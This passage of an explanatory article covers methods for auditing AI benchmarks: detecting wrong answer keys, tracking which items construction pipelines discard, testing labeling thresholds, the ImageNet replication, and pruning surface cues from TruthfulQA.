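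Another model can review the answer keys if it doesn't know what the others answered. For a medical benchmark, *From Small to Large* (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 612 shuffled keys, including some from questions that every model had answered correctly. Opus upheld an objection to 59 of the 94 questions that no model got right and where at least eight of the 12 agreed on another answer. Most of its objections to other questions were milder. It upheld 60 objections to questions that divided the four leading models, but only four of these involved a plainly wrong key, while 39 involved an ambiguous question. Dropping every question Opus objected to raised all the scores by two or three points and changed the ranking only by breaking one tie. Blinding keeps Opus from copying the other models' answers, but Opus can still make the same mistakes, so the researchers released the questions for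 doctors to check.

### Weighing who disagrees

Under Yue and Vance's rule, a question is not flagged if even one model matches the key. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, instead test whether models become more or less likely to match the key as they get stronger. For each question, they fit one curve in which a very strong model would certainly match the key and another in which it never would, and they flag the question if the second fits better. A weak model that happens to match a wrong key therefore makes a flag more likely instead of preventing it.

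The study used 114 models and about 21,000 items from seven benchmarks. Of the 200 items the detector ranked as most suspicious, 95% had wrong labels. Ranking items by how many of the ten best models disagreed with the answer key gave 91.5%. Counting disagreement among all models equally gave 73.5%, so most of the benefit comes from giving strong models more weight. These percentages depend on GPT-5.4's judgments of which labels were wrong. GPT-5.4 combined the opinions of other strong models, so its judgments and the detector may share some mistakes.

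The method needs many models. Precision among the top 100 items was 98% with the full panel and 97% with half of it, but fell to 85% with 15 models and 71% with seven.

Many of the errors came from the way builders had assigned the labels. RM-Bench, for example, tests whether a model can tell which of two answers is better. Its builders had GPT-4o write an answer, added factual errors to make a second version, and labeled the first one better. In the hard version of the chat section, the answer labeled better is very short, while the other is detailed. Land and Bikel's method flagged 32% of these items, compared with fewer than 1% in a multiple-choice version of GSM8K. If the added error is minor and the short answer leaves out most of what the user asked for, a strong model may reasonably prefer the longer one.

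A strong model can also choose a wrong option that is tempting only to models that partly understand the question, and the pattern of answers then looks exactly like the one produced by an incorrect answer key. Land and Bikel therefore treat the items on their list as candidates for human review, much as OpenAI did with the SWE-Bench Pro tasks it flagged.

Known errors can also help identify models that have learned the benchmark instead of the subject, since a model that understands the subject should disagree with a wrong answer key. Skywork-Reward V2, a model for scoring other models' answers, agreed with the suspect labels 78% of the time on preference tests, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have trained on data that overlaps with the benchmarks, or its developers may have tuned it toward the same flawed labeling rules. Land and Bikel couldn't tell which, because Skywork hasn't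 released the training data.

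## Testing and repairing the pipeline itself

Tests on a finished file can find leaked labels and wrong answer keys, but they can't show which items the builders discarded. A team that still has its pipeline and the discarded items can count them, check whether discarding them was justified, and rebuild the benchmark with other settings.

### Counting what each step removes

A retention table lists how many items of each type survive each step. The fraud team's pipeline kept 450 of 500 short conversations and 150 of 500 long ones, but those totals don't reveal which step was responsible. Suppose the steps went like this, with the share of the previous step in brackets:

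| Step | Short conversations left | Long conversations left |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | 500 | 500 |
| Length limit | 500 (100%) | 200 (40%) |
| Removal of duplicates | 480 (96%) | 160 (80%) |
| Label check | 450 (94%) | 150 (94%) |

Short conversations were three times as likely as long ones to survive the pipeline. The length limit favored them by a factor of 2.5 and the removal of duplicates by a factor of 1.2, while the label check discarded short and long conversations at the same rate. The team should look at the length limit first because it had the largest effect.

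The team can also use the table to correct the score. They weight each surviving item by one divided by the retention probability of its type, so a short conversation counts as 1/0.9 and a long one as 1/0.3. Model A's 405 successes on short conversations then count as 450, and its 75 successes on long ones count as 250. The total is 700 out of 1,000, or 70%, which is its true success rate. The weighting raises the standard error from about 1.6 points to 2.2, because the 150 long conversations now carry half the total weight.

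Weighting can't restore a type of item if the pipeline removed every example of it, and it corrects only for the types listed in the table. If the pipeline also removed most conversations in Spanish, a table organized by length wouldn't show it.

### Checking a sample of the rejects

Reviewing a random sample of the discarded items can reveal losses of sound items that nobody thought to tabulate. Reviewers should see these rejects unlabeled and mixed with accepted items, because someone who knows that an item failed a check may look for a fault in it. If they find no sound items among 100 rejects, probably fewer than 3% of all the rejects are sound.

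The team can then run its models on the sound rejects. In the fraud example, all 400 discarded conversations were sound, and model A would handle 220 of them (55%) correctly, compared with 80% of the conversations the team kept. With a sample of 100 rejects, the team could estimate the model's overall success rate to within about four points, so it would learn that 80% is too high even if it never suspected the length limit.

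### Rebuilding with a different threshold

Many pipeline settings are judgment calls. For example, if ten people label each of 1,000 fraud prompts, the team has to decide how many must agree before it keeps a prompt.

| | Prompts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark if nine must agree | 400 | 95% | 85% |
| Extra prompts on which seven or eight agree | 600 | 60% | 75% |
| Benchmark if seven must agree | 1,000 | 74% | 79% |

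Model A wins by ten points under the strict rule and loses by five under the looser one. Both rules are easy to defend, since the strict one gives cleaner labels and the looser one covers more difficult cases. Model A leads whenever clear prompts make up more than 60% of the set. Which model is better therefore depends on how common borderline requests are in real use. The team can't learn that by rebuilding the test set, so it should report both results.

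This kind of test takes less compute than it might seem, because the team runs each model once on all 1,000 candidates and every alternative benchmark is a subset of those results. The team should write down the alternatives before looking at any scores, or somebody could pick the threshold that suits their own model. Settings that change the text of the items, such as truncation length, do need new runs.

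### What recent studies have varied

*RankShift* (2026), a study of software that reads documents, calls unstable rankings "a recognised but understudied problem". Much of the recent work changes how evaluators run a test but not the test items. When Berriche and colleagues standardized nine pipeline settings across their cybersecurity benchmarks, nine of ten models moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark. In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) compared three small open models on five alignment benchmarks. On every benchmark, they could reverse the order of at least one pair of models by changing settings such as the prompt template or the scoring method. On XSTest, which tests for excessive refusal, they could produce all six possible orders.

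Fewer studies vary the construction process itself. *MulTaBench* (2026), a collection of 40 datasets that combine tables with text or images, comes closest to a full threshold test. A dataset is included only if at least three of five prediction models do better with both kinds of data than with either alone, and also gain from adapting the text or image encoding to the task. Its builders repeated the selection with other panels of five from a pool of ten. The accepted datasets stayed largely the same, even when the new panel shared no model with the old one, which is good evidence that the choice of panel didn't determine the collection. Stricter thresholds gradually narrowed the collection to the datasets where adaptation helps most. Neither test shows whether model rankings would hold, and the builders warn that the benchmark can't fairly rank the models they used for selection.

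Other studies do look at rankings:

- *AcuityBench* (2026) tests whether models can judge how urgently a patient needs care, using cases from five sources. Its builders left out each source in turn. The rank correlation with the full benchmark never fell below 0.87, and the best and worst models kept their places. But without one set of cases from Reddit, GPT-5-mini dropped from third to eighth.
- *IDP-Bench* (2026), a privacy benchmark, had a different model generate the scenarios. The rank correlation was about 0.93, though the top two models swapped places. They had been only 0.6 points apart, and the new version had 17 scenarios instead of 97, so the swap could easily be chance.
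- *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) drew 1,000-item tests from a large pool with four different mixes of subjects, and repeated this 100 times. Changing the mix could reverse the order of two models even when the overall leaderboard held.

A fourth result is weaker than it looks. *Benchmark^2* (2026) kept about 35% of the items in existing benchmarks and found that the rankings stayed close to the originals (a rank correlation of 0.93). But it chose items that separate models well and on which stronger models rarely do worse than weaker ones. Items picked that way should reproduce the existing order, so the result is weak evidence of how a different but equally reasonable filter would affect the rankings.

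Together, these studies suggest that changing how a benchmark is built usually reorders the middle of a ranking but not the top or bottom. This pattern is tentative because most of the studies vary one choice on one benchmark.

### The rebuilding of ImageNet

The most careful measurements come from image recognition. ImageNet is a collection of photographs, each labeled with an object it shows. Researchers used it for years to compare image classifiers. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could.

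Recht and colleagues collected candidate photographs from Flickr, which ImageNet's builders had also used, and kept to a similar period. They showed crowd workers grids of 48 images and asked them to select every image that contained a given object, such as a throne. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who selected it is its *selection frequency*. Recht and colleagues built three test sets of 10,000 images each from this same pool, then checked the labels by hand and removed any wrong ones they found.

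| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Change in average accuracy from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Match the frequencies of ImageNet's own images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Take images with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Take the ten most often selected images per object | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The rows differ only in the rule, yet average accuracy changed by 14 points, about the gap between the best and worst of nearly all the neural networks in the study. The order of the models hardly changed. On the matched set, the original leader came third and the original fourth-place model came first, but few others moved far.

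The matched set was supposed to be about as hard as ImageNet, but models scored almost 12 points lower on it. Recht and colleagues doubted that years of tuning to the old test had caused the drop, because the models with the highest original scores lost slightly less than the others. They suspected small differences in how people had judged the images.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to the matching itself. With only about ten workers per image, a measured frequency depends partly on luck. They compare the problem to two piles of coins, one rigged to always land heads and the other fair. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads every time. These now appear to match the rigged coins, but on the next ten flips they will land heads about half the time.

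ImageNet's images had already passed a selection for clarity and the Flickr candidates hadn't, so a candidate's high measured frequency was more likely to be due to chance than an ImageNet image's. In a simplified model with n workers per image, a share n / (n + k) of the rebuilt set has the same frequencies as ImageNet, and the rest resembles the unfiltered candidates. The constant k depends on how the frequencies are spread. With k = 4, as in one of the paper's illustrations, the matching share is 71% with ten workers and 91% with 40.

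Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 new workers judge each image. In the original measurements, the matched set had looked slightly clearer than ImageNet, at 73% against 71%. In the new ones it was less clear, at 80.7% against 85.2%. (Both figures rose, probably because the new study screened its workers.) The researchers estimated how accurate the models would be if the two sets really did match:

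| Correction | Remaining drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 11.7 points |
| Reweight the images by the new frequencies | 5.7 points |
| Also apply a standard correction for the remaining noise | 4.6 points |
| Model the true frequencies directly | 3.6 points (± 1.5) |

By the last estimate, noise in the selection frequencies accounts for about 8 of the 11.7 points. The old data also suggest that noise contributes to the drop, which grew from 12 to 14 points when Engstrom and colleagues repeated the original matching with five workers per image instead of ten.

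The low scores were correct, because the new images were harder. The mistake was to treat the two sets as equally clear. The correction also weakens one argument in the original study, since it's no longer certain that the better models lost less accuracy.

Any pipeline that selects items by a noisy measurement can repeat this mistake, whether the measurement is worker agreement, a judge's score or one model's success on one attempt. The remedy is to use one set of measurements to choose the items and a new set to describe them.

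### Audit-Prune, step by step

A team that finds a cue can try to remove it. Namjoo and colleagues found that negation and other surface features give away many answers in the two-option version of TruthfulQA, and they built a tool called Audit-Prune to try to remove such cues. It uses six features of each answer: the number of negations, whether the answer opens with a negation, the rate of hedging words, the word count, the average word length and the variety of words.

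1. It fits a simple classifier that predicts from these features whether an answer is true. On the full 790 pairs, the AUC is 0.715.
2. It gives each pair a score for how strongly it reinforces the pattern. For each feature, it takes the gap between the true and the false answer, in standard deviations. If the gap points the same way as the average gap in the dataset, it multiplies the size of the gap by the size of the classifier's weight for that feature and adds the result to the score. Otherwise it adds nothing.
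3. It removes the pair with the highest score, refits the classifier and scores the remaining pairs again. It repeats this until the AUC is no higher than a chosen target, here 0.53.
4. It goes back through the removed pairs and restores any that don't push the AUC above the target. It makes further passes until it can't restore any more.

One question about breaking a mirror has the true answer "Nothing in particular happens" and the false answer "You have seven years of bad luck". If the true answer is two standard deviations higher on negations and the classifier's weight for that feature is 0.8, negation adds 1.6 to the score, because true answers in TruthfulQA contain more negations on average. Length adds nothing, because the true answer is shorter here and true answers in the dataset tend to be longer. A high score makes this pair an early candidate for removal.

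The tool removed 403 pairs and restored 89, leaving 476 with an AUC of 0.528. Refitting after each removal was essential. When Namjoo and colleagues instead scored all the pairs once and removed them in order of score, the AUC never fell below 0.583, perhaps because removing too many pairs with one cue creates the opposite pattern.

They also tried other targets, so this is one of the few repairs with a published threshold test. The last column compares the ranking of 14 open models on each subset with their ranking on all 790 pairs.

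| Target AUC | Pairs kept | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 335 | 0.916 |
| 0.53 | 476 | 0.915 |
| 0.56 | 536 | 0.976 |
| 0.57 | 497 | 0.991 |
| 0.60 | 598 | 0.958 |
| 0.70 | 766 | 1.000 |

Relaxing the target from 0.56 to 0.57 made the tool keep 39 fewer pairs, though a looser target should allow it to keep at least as many. The tool makes the best choice at each step without searching all the combinations, so it can miss larger subsets that would also meet the target, as Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge.

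### What the repair costs

The cleaned version, TruthfulQA-476, has 40% fewer pairs than the original. This raises the standard error from 1.6 to 2.1 percentage points for a model that gets 70% right.

The removals also weren't even. Namjoo and colleagues describe them as broad, and every category did keep at least one pair, but their own retention table is lopsided:

| Category | Pairs before | Pairs after |
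|---|---|---|
| Politics | 10 | 1 |
| Nutrition | 16 | 3 |
| Superstitions | 22 | 6 |
| Myths and fairytales | 21 | 6 |
| Misconceptions | 100 | 78 |
| Subjective | 9 | 9 |

The losses among superstitions make sense, because "nothing happens" is so often the right answer. But superstitions are among the main things TruthfulQA was designed to test. The repair removed some leakage and also introduced a selection artifact. Anyone can see this artifact in the category counts and reweight the categories.

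Audit-Prune also can't remove a cue that its six features don't capture. Namjoo and colleagues compared it with AFLite, which removes examples that a classifier finds predictable. AFLite's 476-pair subset still had an AUC of 0.603 on the six features. That comparison favors Audit-Prune, which had optimized this same AUC, while AFLite may have removed cues that the six features miss. A fairer test would use a third classifier not used in either method.

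The coin problem applies here too. The 0.528 is likely to be somewhat too favorable, because it comes from the same audit that decided which pairs to keep. Namjoo and colleagues label it as an estimate made after selection.

### Rewriting the items or dropping the options

A team could rewrite the mirror question's true answer as "You get broken glass" instead of deleting the question. Rewriting keeps the topic and the sample size, but someone has to check every new sentence, because a small change in wording can change whether it's true.

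Namjoo and colleagues had this problem when they asked a model to write their test pairs with reversed cues. In an early batch, some answers meant to be false were true because the model had negated the myth itself. They rewrote the instructions, but the model still changed the meaning of some claims. For example, it turned the claim that Napoleon was well below average height into the claim that no soldier was shorter. Of 240 pairs the model generated, 131 made it into the final set after automatic checks and a comparison with written sources. Reversing a cue is harder than balancing it, so a rewrite that only balances cues should lose fewer items, but it would need similar checking.

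A more thorough change is to drop the answer options and have models write their own answers, so they can't exploit the wording of the options. Chandak and colleagues propose this, with a grader that compares each answer with a reference. But the grader may reject a correct answer in an unexpected form or give credit for an apology instead of an answer. Some questions, including many in WMDP-Bio, also make no sense without their options.

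For a new benchmark, written answers seem the best default if the team has the resources to validate the grader. Rewriting suits small sets whose topics are hard to replace. Pruning is the quickest way to repair an existing benchmark because it keeps only items that people have already checked. It works best when the builders publish the full set alongside the cleaned one.

### When the right order is enough

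There is a serious case for leaving flawed benchmarks alone. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), and has studied why they drove progress despite their faults. One explanation associated with him is that flawed data can still rank models correctly. A researcher choosing between two designs mostly needs to know which is better, so wrong scores do little harm if they are all wrong in the same direction.

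ImageNet supports this, and Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of why. Suppose each classifier has a single level of skill, s, and the difficulty of the images follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Under their assumptions, the classifier's accuracy is:

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Accuracy always rises with skill, whatever the values of μ and σ. Harder images therefore lower every score but can't change the order. With σ = 1, for example:

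| | Easier images (μ = 0) | Harder images (μ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| More skilled classifier (s = 1.5) | 86% | 76% |
| Less skilled classifier (s = 1.0) | 76% | 64% |

The argument assumes that the benchmark measures a single skill. In the labeling threshold example, model A was better at clear prompts and model B at borderline ones, so changing the mix of prompts changed which model scored higher. Language models probably vary in this way more than image classifiers do, because developers train them for different uses and tune their refusals differently. An artifact that only some models exploit, such as a fix left in a repository's history, can also change the ranking.

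A developer can't tell from even a perfect ranking whether the safest model is safe enough. Safety decisions often depend on whether a score meets a fixed limit, such as a maximum rate of harmful answers. With a pass mark of 80%, the more skilled classifier in the table passes on the easier images and fails on the harder ones, although it ranks first on both.

In real safety tests, too, model rankings can stay mostly stable while scores change. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested 12 versions of a judge model's instructions for grading six models on HarmBench. The rankings agreed well, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.89, and the safest and least safe models kept their places almost every time. But in the copyright category, the measured rate of harmful behavior varied by 39.6 points depending on the instructions.

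In *SafetyRepro*, Li and colleagues also ran one model on TruthfulQA through three widely used software packages, and its scores differed by up to 21.7 points. They stress that the packages don't score quite the same thing, but a reader who sees only "TruthfulQA" and a score wouldn't know that. They also give a formula for how often a pass mark produces conflicting verdicts. If a share p of n reasonable settings gives a pass, two different settings chosen at random disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) × n / (n − 1). With 48 settings, half of which give a pass, the probability is 51%.

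The defense of rankings is therefore sound for much of machine learning research but weak for decisions about whether to release a model. A team that has to apply a limit should calculate the score under every reasonable version of the pipeline and use the least favorable result. If model A needs 90% to pass, it fails, because it scores 95% under the strict labeling rule but only 74% under the looser one.

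### What builders should publish

Other people can run these tests only if the benchmark's builders release what the tests require. Recht and colleagues chose ImageNet partly because its builders had documented their process carefully, but still found it "astonishingly hard" to reproduce the original mix of images. Engstrom and colleagues could recheck the matching because they had the individual workers' judgments.

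Safety benchmarks often fail to meet even the basic standard of having code that runs. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examined 31 benchmarks on jailbreaks, prompt injection and hallucination from November 2022 to November 2024. Two researchers independently tried to run the example scripts in each public repository, with a limit of four hours for setup and debugging, and the study counted the better result. Only 12 of the 31 benchmarks (39%) ran without changes, and 16% had flawless installation instructions. Four had no public repository, so the share that ran without changes was 44% among the 27 with public code.

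Broken code can affect scores as well as waste time. Some repositories rely on OpenAI's Python library without specifying a version, and a major update to the library broke older scripts. Each user then has to find a fix, and two users with different fixes may no longer be running the same test. Chu and colleagues found that researchers cite benchmarks more often when the code works immediately, so builders have their own interest in maintaining it. They found no clear link between citations and more general measures of code quality.

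Working code is usually enough to run a benchmark but may not be enough to rebuild it. To make rebuilding possible, builders would need to publish the number of items of each type before and after every step, every threshold, the exact versions of the models used as filters or judges, and the rejected items with the reason for each rejection. Bean and colleagues recommend that anyone who modifies an existing dataset explain the changes and report results on both versions. Error bars would also help, since only 16.0% of the benchmarks in their review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

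Safety teams can't always release everything. Chu and colleagues found repositories where anyone could get successful jailbreak responses, with no warning or access control, and only 6% of the benchmarks included any ethical guidance. A team with a file of rejected fraud prompts could publish the counts and settings but give the prompts only to researchers it has vetted.
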